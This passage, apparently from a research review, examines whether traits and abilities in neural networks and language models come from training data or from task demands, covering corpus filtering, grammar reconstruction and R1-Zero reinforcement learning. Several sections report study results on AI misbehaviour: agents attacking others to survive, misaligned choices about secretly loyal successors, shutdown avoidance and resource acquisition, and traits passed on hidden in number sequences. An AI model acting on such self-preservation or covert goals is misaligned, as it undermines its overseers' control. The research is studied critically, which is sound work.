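The study makes it plausible that people show these effects because they need to recognise individuals. It can't rule out that human brains have a separate mechanism that would produce the effects without practice.

### Hearing octaves

Two notes are an *octave* apart if one has twice the frequency of the other, and many listeners hear them as the same note at different heights. Researchers disagree about whether people learn to hear notes this way. Three-month-old infants seem to be sensitive to the similarity. But when people sang back melodies from another register, those in the United States tended to sing the same notes an octave away, while members of an Amazonian group with little exposure to Western music did not.

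Grasse and Tata asked whether exposure to music is enough for networks to develop octave equivalence, or whether they need training on a musical task. They started with two networks trained to fill in hidden stretches of recorded speech. They continued this training on 460 hours of speech and 460 hours of music, which exposed the networks to music without giving them a musical task. Then they trained the networks to transcribe piano recordings by identifying which of the 88 keys were sounding at each moment.

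To test for octave equivalence, researchers played the networks notes from 30 instruments and measured how much the networks' activity differed between each pair of notes. They compared the results with two ideal patterns. In one, the difference increases with the distance in pitch. In the other, notes an octave apart are alike.

| Training | Represents pitch height | Treats octaves as alike |
|---|---|---|
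| Speech only | Yes | No |
| Speech, then speech and music | Yes | No |
| Speech, then speech recognition | Yes | No |
| Speech and music, then transcription | Yes | Yes |

The speech-recognition networks also learned from labelled examples, so labels alone don't explain the difference. A separate network trained only on music, without transcription, didn't show clear octave equivalence either.

The paper does not fully separate the effect of exposure from the effect of task, because the exposure stage used varied music and the transcription stage used only piano. Training the same networks to fill in hidden stretches of the piano recordings would remove the difference in music. Grasse and Tata also report only one trained network for each base network and condition, and their statistics compare 30 instruments rather than repeated training runs.

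It is also unclear how much of the octave equivalence comes from human music. The labels treat the 88 keys as separate and don't mark octaves, but composers often have the same note played in two octaves at once, and a network could learn the connection from that. Octave equivalence could also come from the physics of sound. A note contains fainter tones at multiples of its frequency, and when two notes are an octave apart, the lower one contains all the fainter tones of the higher one. Grasse and Tata suggest that octave equivalence may help a network separate many simultaneous notes. Training on random combinations of piano notes would preserve the physics and the transcription task but remove the habits of composers. If octave equivalence still appeared, human composition would not be its source.

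They are cautious about applying the result to people. Many people who have never studied music hear octaves as alike, so musical training can't be necessary for this. One alternative they mention is that infants learn to hear octaves this way by imitating adult voices, which are in a different octave from their own, though budgerigars also imitate sounds and failed tests of octave equivalence.

### Before any training

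Some features that researchers might credit to a task exist before training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) showed pictures to image networks with random weights. Some units responded more to faces than to other things, and their responses shared several properties with those of face-selective neurons in monkeys. These responses were enough to detect faces in pictures. Other units responded selectively to various objects.

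The same laboratory found a similar result for number. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, report units that respond most to a particular number of dots, again in a network with random weights. They explain these units as combinations of simpler ones whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number of dots increases. They could also use the network's responses to judge which of two pictures contained more dots. This is consistent with the finding by Cho and colleagues that their untrained network did almost as well as the trained one on the easier of two tests. It also weakens the objection that the apparent number tuning comes from testing units on too few images.

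Finding face-selective units in a face-trained network is therefore no reason to attribute them to the training. But other things a network does with faces can depend on training. The inversion effect in Dobs and colleagues' study depended on training to tell people apart, which is much harder than detecting a face in a picture.

Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections could also give a newborn animal its first crude selectivity for faces. If so, explaining that selectivity would require neither a task nor experience with faces. But the networks' architecture isn't random. Engineers modeled its layers of local detectors on the brain's visual system, so evolution may have contributed to the result by shaping that system.

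## Language models trained with a subject removed

The trainers of a face-recognition network choose every picture in its training data, but nobody selects a language model's training text that closely. That text covers so much of what people have written that almost anything the model does could have come from it.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents built on eight commercial language models in a simulated 30-by-30 grid with scattered sources of energy. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy with others, reproduce for 150 units, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but never told them to survive. The agents gathered energy anyway, and when energy was plentiful, those built on GPT-4o-mini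 reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially.

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half of them. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but complied in only a third of trials when the path crossed poison that would kill the agent. Three models complied every time despite the poison.

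Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behaviour to human text, which they describe as permeated with survival-oriented reasoning. That is plausible, but the rules of the simulation suggest another explanation. An agent without energy can't do anything, so a system that understands the rules and has anything to do later can work out that it should gather energy, even if it hasn't picked up an attachment to life from human writing. Nobody trained the agents in the simulation, so its demands could affect them only through what they inferred from the instructions. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and all eight models had learned from human text, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The models' developers had also trained them to act as assistants, which is a third possible source of the behaviour and may explain why the models differed so much.

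One result hints at the influence of text. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. They suggest that its aggression may reflect genuine survival instincts, because it faded when survival was only a game. But the added sentence changed only the kind of situation the text describes, while the rules and the energy gained from an attack stayed the same. A model that acts as people would in such a situation might well respond to that change. The evidence for either explanation is weak. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition, and a difference at least this large would then arise by chance about 8% of the time.

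The missing comparison is a model that understands the rules but has not read survival-oriented text. An agent that learned by trial and error without any text would not be a suitable comparison, because it needs a reward, and a reward for staying alive would itself supply the motive. The alternative is to train a language model on a corpus that excludes the suspected source of the motive. Removing everything about survival would leave little human writing, but researchers have removed narrower subjects.

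### Removing a subject step by step

In filtered training, researchers define the target subject, flag the documents that contain it, remove them, train a new model on the rest, and test that model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used this procedure in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

The researchers defined the target with a collection of 24,453 documents on relevant topics. A language model extracted key terms from these documents, and a program searched the training corpus for them. About 92% of the corpus passed because it contained fewer than two of the terms. The remaining documents could then go to a classifier that the researchers had trained to distinguish hazardous texts from harmless biology. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document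 with two or more terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of documents there.

A filter that is too lenient lets through some text on the target subject, and one that is too strict also removes text on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately made theirs too strict. That suits a safety measure, but it makes the comparison less clean because the filter also removed some ordinary biology.

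The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They repeated some documents in the filtered data to reach that total. In the milder version of the filtering, they repeated documents that contained suspicious terms but that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The reasoning is the same as for replacing deleted mathematics with chemistry problems.

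On the public multiple-choice test of the removed subject, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can seem to know a subject it has never read about. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which a model has to judge each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

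The filtered models also relearned the subject slowly, even over 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models trained on the full corpus, whose knowledge of the subject they then suppressed by scrambling the network's activity on hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid the suppression but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject, because they lacked the knowledge that the other models still held. Only the filtered models are useful for questions about origins, because hiding a structure doesn't show whether it would have formed without the data. Slow relearning is one reason a failed restoration test is hard to interpret.

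Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to use them. When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. The researchers also wrote false documents about the subject and trained the filtered models further on them, expecting the models to become even more ignorant. Instead, the models' scores often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology writing made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

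### Reconstruction from indirect evidence

Facts, such as which mutations a laboratory observed in a virus, are relatively easy to remove because little else in a corpus implies them. A regularity is harder to remove because a model may *reconstruct* it, inferring the missing pattern from related material that the filter left in place. Research on how children learn grammar calls such material indirect evidence. As *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains, direct evidence for a rule consists of observed examples of it, whereas indirect evidence is other data from which a learner has to infer that something is grammatical.

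Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, traced how language models could reconstruct a type of phrase removed from their training text to a source in the remaining text. Phrases of this type, such as "a beautiful five days", are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Only 2,448 occurred in the corpus of 100 million words, about as much language as a person might plausibly encounter while growing up. Misra and Mahowald removed the phrases, added other text from the corpus to keep its size the same, and trained three models on each version.

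In the test, a model had to assign a higher probability to the correct phrase than to each of four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70% of the time, and models trained without any phrases of the correct form were right 47% of the time.

The filter caught 17 of 18 examples in a sample that the researchers checked by hand, so it might have missed others. To test what a few hundred missed examples could do, they took an otherwise full corpus and put 300 of the genuine phrases in a scrambled order, as in "five beautiful a days". If 300 examples were enough to teach a construction, the models should have become better at the scrambled one, but the results hardly changed.

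Misra and Mahowald also removed constructions they thought were related, to find out what the models had learned from instead. One group contained phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural as a single amount. Models trained without these gave the unseen phrase a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing a much larger amount of unrelated text had less effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the unseen phrase. Surface resemblance was therefore a poor guide to where the knowledge came from, and a filter that removes whatever looks like its target may leave in the related text that a model learns most from.

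Language models often reconstruct grammatical constructions that were removed from their training text. In *Filtered Corpus Training*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) built 15 filters for different constructions and trained 160 models on Wikipedia text, using LSTMs and transformers, the architecture of current language models. They trained each architecture with five seeds per filter and cut every corpus to the same number of sentences. A model passed an item if it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly different ungrammatical one. On the constructions that the filters had removed, average accuracy fell by 5.4 points for LSTMs and 4.6 points for transformers, though it fell far more for some constructions than for others.

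| Construction removed | Example of a correct sentence | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject with a prepositional phrase | "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | −23.2 points | −7.9 points |
| "Only" with a word like "ever" | "Only Bill would ever complain" | −6.9 points | −29.3 points |
| Pronoun as the subject of a clause | "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" | No change | No change |

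The same evidence was removed for both architectures, but each could do without a different part of it. Whether a model can reconstruct something therefore depends on its architecture as well as the corpus.

Filtering can also weaken a model's preference for the right sentence without changing its score. In the pronoun example, both architectures got every item right with and without the filter, but the average gap in log-probability between the right and the wrong sentence fell from 8.3 to below 5. On a harder test, the smaller gap might have led to errors. For at least one filter, which removed certain uses of "at least" and "at most", Patil and colleagues could not tell which of the remaining sentences the models had learned the rule from. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) investigates such cases with influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed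 to a particular output.

A structure that survives filtering can still have come from people. In these experiments, the filter removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" but left related ones like "a few days", which people also wrote. The models therefore still inherited their grammar from human text, though less directly, and the results refute only the claim that they had memorised the structure.

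### Text about how AI behaves

Habits of behaviour fall somewhere between facts and grammar. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they have read that AI systems do. They used lists of terms to filter out text about AI and hostile mentions of other intelligent non-human characters. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, and they replaced the flagged documents with others drawn at random. They also trained two models on the unfiltered corpus plus extra documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's extra documents showed AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, and the other's showed them behaving well.

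The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Other questions are about avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The researchers wrote the extra documents around the questions based on articles. They held back the questions based on textbooks to see whether the effects would carry over to them.

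| Training corpus | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned answers on both sets of questions, which is some evidence that such text contributes to them. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers far more, and this effect also carried over to the textbook questions, unlike the effect of documents about badly behaved AI.

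The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model whose choices didn't depend on the actions' content would choose the misaligned one half of the time. The unfiltered model's 45% might reflect a real preference on some questions, or it might be mostly guessing. The rise to 51% is just as ambiguous. The figures of 31% and 9% are further from 50%, so they are better evidence that a model has learned some expectation of what an AI assistant would do.

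Tice and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, using about 20,000 GPU hours for each, so their error bars cover variation in the wording of the prompt but not in the random seed. They also had no control for the filtering itself, such as a model trained after removing text on some other subject that made up 9% of the corpus. The filter removed neutral as well as alarming discussion of AI, so even a clear result would only show the effect of text about AI in general.

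Later training also changed the effect of the data. The researchers trained all the models as assistants in the same way, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained with documents about well-behaved AI still chose fewer misaligned actions than the unfiltered one, 9% against 34%. But the model trained with extra documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more pretraining data about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, the pretraining corpus alone is not enough to predict how a finished chatbot will behave.

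Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what Masumori and Ikegami proposed, but it tests a narrower claim. The filtered corpus still contained novels, histories and news reports in which people struggle to stay alive. If such writing makes a model choose to avoid shutdown, it may account for some of the remaining 31%.

### Removing everything after 1930

With a cut-off date, researchers don't have to decide what each document is about. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The books, newspapers, patents and court decisions in its training text contain nothing about the internet or chatbots, but they do include stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers, since both *Frankenstein* and the play that introduced the word "robot" predate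 1931.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing. On the model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the developers offer the twin for controlled comparisons. But the two corpora differ in more than their dates. The old texts had to be scanned from paper, and conventional software makes many mistakes when it transcribes scans. In a separate test, models trained on such transcriptions got only 30% of the benefit of training on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The mix of subjects differs too. Talkie does worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, and leaving out questions about things that didn't exist in 1930 only halves the gap. A behaviour that appears in only one of the models could therefore come from the date, the scanning errors or the kinds of documents.

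The filter also let some later text through, because old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the larger one has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Newer transcription systems, which use language models, misread fewer letters, but they sometimes insert modern facts into old texts.

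Despite the leaks, there is little reason to think that the corpus taught talkie any Python, a programming language from the 1990s. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text a few example programs in the prompt and asked for new ones. The models did far worse than their modern counterparts and succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write the function that moves it back. Like O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, talkie could use information in the prompt that its training had not supplied.

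Turning talkie into a chatbot brought back modern influence. The developers first trained it on etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar old books with a regular structure. They then rewarded answers that a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated highly, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, the smaller version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. The developers acknowledge the problem and hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future. For now, only the model from before the chatbot training is suitable for studying what old text alone produces.

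### Leakage through data that models write

Talkie's lists were easy to notice, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which a model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A second model trains on these numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the second model sometimes names the cat, and it may exclaim "Purrfect!" The effect has appeared in several model families, including GPT-4.1, Qwen and Gemma.

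Neither a filter for text about cats nor a person who read all of those numbers would find anything to remove. If subliminal learning affected pretraining, no audit of the documents' content could guarantee that the model had not learned an excluded trait.

The effect may matter less in pretraining from scratch. Cloud and colleagues did not see it when the two models came from different base models, and a model that starts from new random weights does not share a base model with the chatbots whose text is on the web. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas pretraining from scratch adjusts all the weights. If either limit holds, the risk is greatest in the last stages of training, when developers often train a model on the output of a closely related one.

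Ordinary leakage through model-written text doesn't depend on any of this, so it is safest to leave such text out, for instance by using only documents written before language models were widely used.

### A corpus without consciousness

A proposal to test whether a language model has anything to report about consciousness besides what people have written faces all these difficulties. A chatbot that describes its feelings may only be continuing human text, just as it may when it writes "I". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed a way round this in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). Developers would train an AI on carefully chosen data about balls, castles and toys, with no mention of consciousness and only the most superficial talk of experience. Then someone would explain to it what people mean by consciousness. Sutskever would find it convincing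 if the AI replied that it had been feeling the same thing and hadn't known how to put it. He thought the test would have to wait for systems that can learn quickly from less data.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had already proposed a related test. They would ask an AI increasingly demanding questions about ideas that come easily to beings with inner experience, such as a mind that leaves its body or survives death. The answers would count only if the AI could not have learned these ideas from people, so its developers would have to keep it away from human discussion of them.

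A 2026 proposal was to carry out such an experiment with a full-sized language model. Its proposers estimated that computing would cost $3 million to $30 million. They want a model with about a trillion weights because they accept a claim that interesting introspective abilities don't appear below 70 billion. Others replied that 30 billion might be enough. One researcher had already trained models with about 3 billion weights on a corpus filtered in this way, and had spent more than a month trying to make the filters catch everything.

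The experiment could help explain a finding about current models. When researchers turned down activity associated with deception inside a language model, it claimed to be conscious, and when they turned that activity up, it denied being conscious. Perhaps the model represents itself as conscious and treats the denial as a lie. Or perhaps it has learned from human text that practically everything that speaks is conscious, so any speaker who denies being conscious seems to be lying. A model trained without text about consciousness could not have learned this directly, so the second explanation would become less likely if that model showed the same pattern.

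O'Brien and colleagues' experiment shows a weakness in Sutskever's version. Their filtered models did well on a removed subject as soon as the prompt contained the relevant passage. An AI that has just heard an explanation of consciousness could also use it to give an eloquent answer, whether or not it recognises anything. Chatbots also tend to agree with the people they talk to. A simple control would be to describe, in equal detail, an invented inner state that nobody has ever had. If the AI says it has been feeling that too, its claim to recognise consciousness is little evidence that it does.

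The more serious difficulty is deciding how much to remove. Suppose the filter takes out only explicit discussion of consciousness. The corpus still contains an enormous amount of fiction in which characters wonder, remember, hide their thoughts and wish they had acted differently. From this, a model could reconstruct the idea of an inner life in the way that Misra and Mahowald's models reconstructed "a beautiful five days" from "a few days", and a positive result would be weak evidence of anything else. Now suppose the filter removes all of that as well. It would take out most novels, diaries and letters, along with much ordinary conversation. The model might then fail to understand the questions, and its silence would be weak evidence too. (Wu and Xiao avoided the problem by giving their agents no language at all.)

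The proposers would ask philosophers to help decide what counts as being about consciousness, have an independent tester try to get mentions of consciousness past the filter, and publish the removed documents so that others could check them. These measures help to catch explicit mentions, but they don't settle which borderline documents to remove. For example, the proposers don't know whether to keep a biology textbook that describes how organisms react to harmful stimuli.

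They also suggest training a second model with a different philosophical concept removed, and others have proposed removing love. This is a much better control than deleting random text because it measures how readily a model reconstructs abstract human ideas in general. If the models recover consciousness and love about equally well, the result is probably ordinary reconstruction. If they recover consciousness much better, the difference would be interesting but might only mean that fiction contains more indirect evidence about consciousness than about love.

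Another approach for the researcher with the smaller models is to avoid the vocabulary and test for the strange intuitions people have about their experience. For example, many people find it conceivable that someone else sees green wherever they see red, and think they could be wrong about what an experience means but not about having it. A model could express such intuitions without knowing the word "consciousness", so a heavily filtered model would be less likely to fail simply because it didn't understand the question. But philosophers and novelists have written about these intuitions, so the filter would have to remove their accounts too.

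Following Misra and Mahowald's method, researchers could filter in stages instead of choosing one side of the dilemma. They would first remove explicit discussion of consciousness, then descriptions of feelings, then first-person narration, and compare each stage with the removal of an equal amount of unrelated text. If the model talks less about an inner life as the related text is removed, but its general command of language remains intact, it was probably reconstructing the idea from that text. If the talk persists at every stage, reconstruction becomes less likely but still possible. Each stage needs several training runs, which would be very expensive for a model with a trillion weights. Staged filtering looks much more practical at the scale the proposers plan to start with, a small model and a budget of less than $100,000.

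## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Researchers can filter a corpus to remove part of what a language model inherits, or they can leave the corpus unchanged and study what a later stage of training adds. The best-known example of the second approach is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which stops to check its work when solving problems. After pretraining, its developers rewarded it only for giving correct answers and following a simple format.

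The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1-Zero on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. AlphaGo Zero, which the name recalls, started from random weights. The "Zero" in R1-Zero refers to the number of worked examples the model imitated between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers normally have a model imitate such examples, in a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, to show it what good answers look like. Skipping this stage removed one human contribution but kept a much larger one, the pretraining text.

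### The claim about R1-Zero

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the training. At each step, the model receives 32 questions with checkable answers, for example in mathematics or programming, and writes 16 responses to each. A program gives one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for marking off the reasoning from the answer in the required way. An algorithm called GRPO then compares each response with the others to the same question. If response i earns reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

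Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 responses have the right format and four are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If none is correct, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have a correct response in a group of 16 less than 2% of the time, so what reinforcement learning can teach depends heavily on what the model can already do.

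Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common. In one solution, the model interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The developers concluded that they had only given the model the right incentives, without teaching it how to reason, and that it had developed self-checking and longer reasoning on its own. They described its exploration as "independent of human priors".

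The word counts are weaker evidence than they look. The list includes "but" and "however", and longer responses contain more of most words. "Wait" spiked after step 8,000, but the developers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200 and report that length and accuracy both jumped then.

An appendix to the same paper also weakens the claim of independence. In it, the developers acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. They think this enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. R1-Zero also sometimes switches between Chinese and English in the middle of a solution. The reward did not depend on the language, and the developers suspect the habit comes from pretraining text that was mostly in those two languages. By Lorenz's argument,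 a reward for correct answers can't have taught the model that English speakers say "wait" when they notice a mistake, though it could have affected how often the model wrote the word and whether a useful correction followed.

### Reflection before the reward

To find out what the reward added, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics questions. They counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword search and a language model flagged it. The base model already produced a fair number of reflective responses, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested did too. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. So the reward did not introduce self-checking, though it probably made it more frequent.

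Base models might have picked up the habit from the output of earlier reasoning models on the web. DeepSeek-AI tested this by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before the first such model, OpenAI's o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. A large gain therefore doesn't require text from reasoning models. But the experiment rules out only that source, and the habit could still come from human text, since people had been writing out and correcting mathematical solutions long before.

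A flaw in GRPO may also explain some of the growth in length. GRPO, as Liu and colleagues describe it, divides a response's effect on the weights by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000, so the model learns to write longer wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model without this division, length still rose with the reward, but it stopped rising when the reward levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter. They didn't retrain R1-Zero, so it isn't known how much of its growth the flaw explains.

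They also found that the size of a gain depends on how researchers prompt the model beforehand. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored very differently depending on the *template*, the standard wording around each question. After training, it reached about 40% with every template if the training questions suited that template.

| Template | Average accuracy on five tests before training | Approximate gain |
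|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen's own | 24.2% | 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | 7 points |

Someone who tested only the first template would credit reinforcement learning with an ability that the base model already had but didn't show with that template. In a critique of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that anyone claiming training improved reasoning should at least show that the trained model outperforms the base model when the base model is given a few examples in its prompt, a method that requires no further training.

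### The same reward with different starting habits

If pretraining supplies the habits and the reward only strengthens them, a model without them should gain less. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and had identical training, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

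Before reinforcement learning, Qwen was more inclined than Llama to check results, give up a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on solutions written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

| What Llama imitated first | Result after reinforcement learning |
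|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions with empty reasoning | 30–35% |
| Placeholder tokens of the same length as real reasoning | 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | As good as Qwen, or better |
| Only wrong solutions showing all four habits | The same as with correct ones |

The placeholders are a sham control because they give the model just as many tokens to write but no habits to copy. Wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones, so the benefit can't have come from the right answers. In the model that began with all four habits, the reward made checking work and abandoning bad approaches more common, while the other two habits faded.

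Another experiment comes close to a clean train-time ablation. Gandhi and colleagues selected two sets of mathematical web pages, one rich in the four habits and one with hardly any. They had a language model rewrite both sets in the same format, then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one or the other. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the first set matched Qwen, while the control improved little. The two sets could still differ in other ways, because pages where the writer backtracks may also contain harder problems.

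In these experiments, the task demand and the inherited prior had an effect only in combination, as in the second invented table on interacting causes. But the reward that failed to create the habits in Llama might have succeeded with more training. Gandhi and colleagues trained their models for 250 steps, while R1-Zero was trained for more than forty times as many.

Other results also suggest that the gains depend on the starting model. DeepSeek-AI reports that reinforcement learning achieved nothing useful with its early base models, which had 7 and 16 billion weights, and worked only with models of 32 billion or more. Size can't be the whole reason, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, improved with 7 billion weights. Similarly, Liu and colleagues got minimal gain from Llama-3.2-3B until they continued its pretraining on mathematical text.

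### Gains from random and wrong rewards

One test kept the training procedure but removed the task. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the model itself gave most often | 27.1 points |
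| The correct answer, with only one training question | 26.0 points |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance | 21.4 points |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 points |

Rewarding correct answers improved this model's score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The same spurious rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. A team that tested only Qwen could have credited almost any reward with improving the model.

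*Spurious Rewards* explains why random rewards don't cancel out, even though a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. To keep training stable, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a certain proportion. If that limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit of 108%, so the limit never blocks upward pushes, but it stops downward pushes at 72%. Over many updates, the model's existing tendencies become stronger. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to reason in programming code, even when they can't run it, and their answers are more often right when they reason this way. Llama doesn't have this habit, so the same mechanism can't strengthen it.

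A similar improvement is easy to get without training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, removing the template raised the same Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.6% to 69.0%, a gain of 18.4 points. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to the questions raised accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default. The experiments differ, but these gains are so close to the 21.4 points from random rewards that training with those rewards probably taught the model little.

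A competing explanation is *contamination*, meaning that Qwen's pretraining data already contained the test questions and answers. Reinforcement learning would then make the model better at recalling those answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for this, and finds that only correct rewards produce steady gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches Qwen2.5 for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. But it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that contamination caused the improvement. The model could also have improved on those questions by reasoning in code more often, a habit it had before reinforcement learning.

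Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. They used training questions that they believe Qwen2.5-Math had never seen. They agree that limiting the updates makes a model's output more predictable, but found that predictability alone doesn't improve accuracy. Even if the training questions were new to the model, the test questions may not have been.

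Whether the reward depends on correctness does matter in some cases. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic reasoning problems with rewards for correct answers and compared it with matched controls. Some controls used rewards that did not depend on whether the answer was correct, and another trained the model to imitate 100,000 correct solutions. Only rewards for correct answers improved reasoning on other tasks and made responses longer, up to 5,600 tokens. Imitation made the model a narrow specialist that lost some of its general reasoning ability.

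### What the base model can do with many attempts

A model that gives better answers may have gained an ability or may just use an old one more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish the two by letting models attempt each question many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called *pass@k*, is

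1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. An invented example with two questions shows how this can happen.

| | First question | Second question | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

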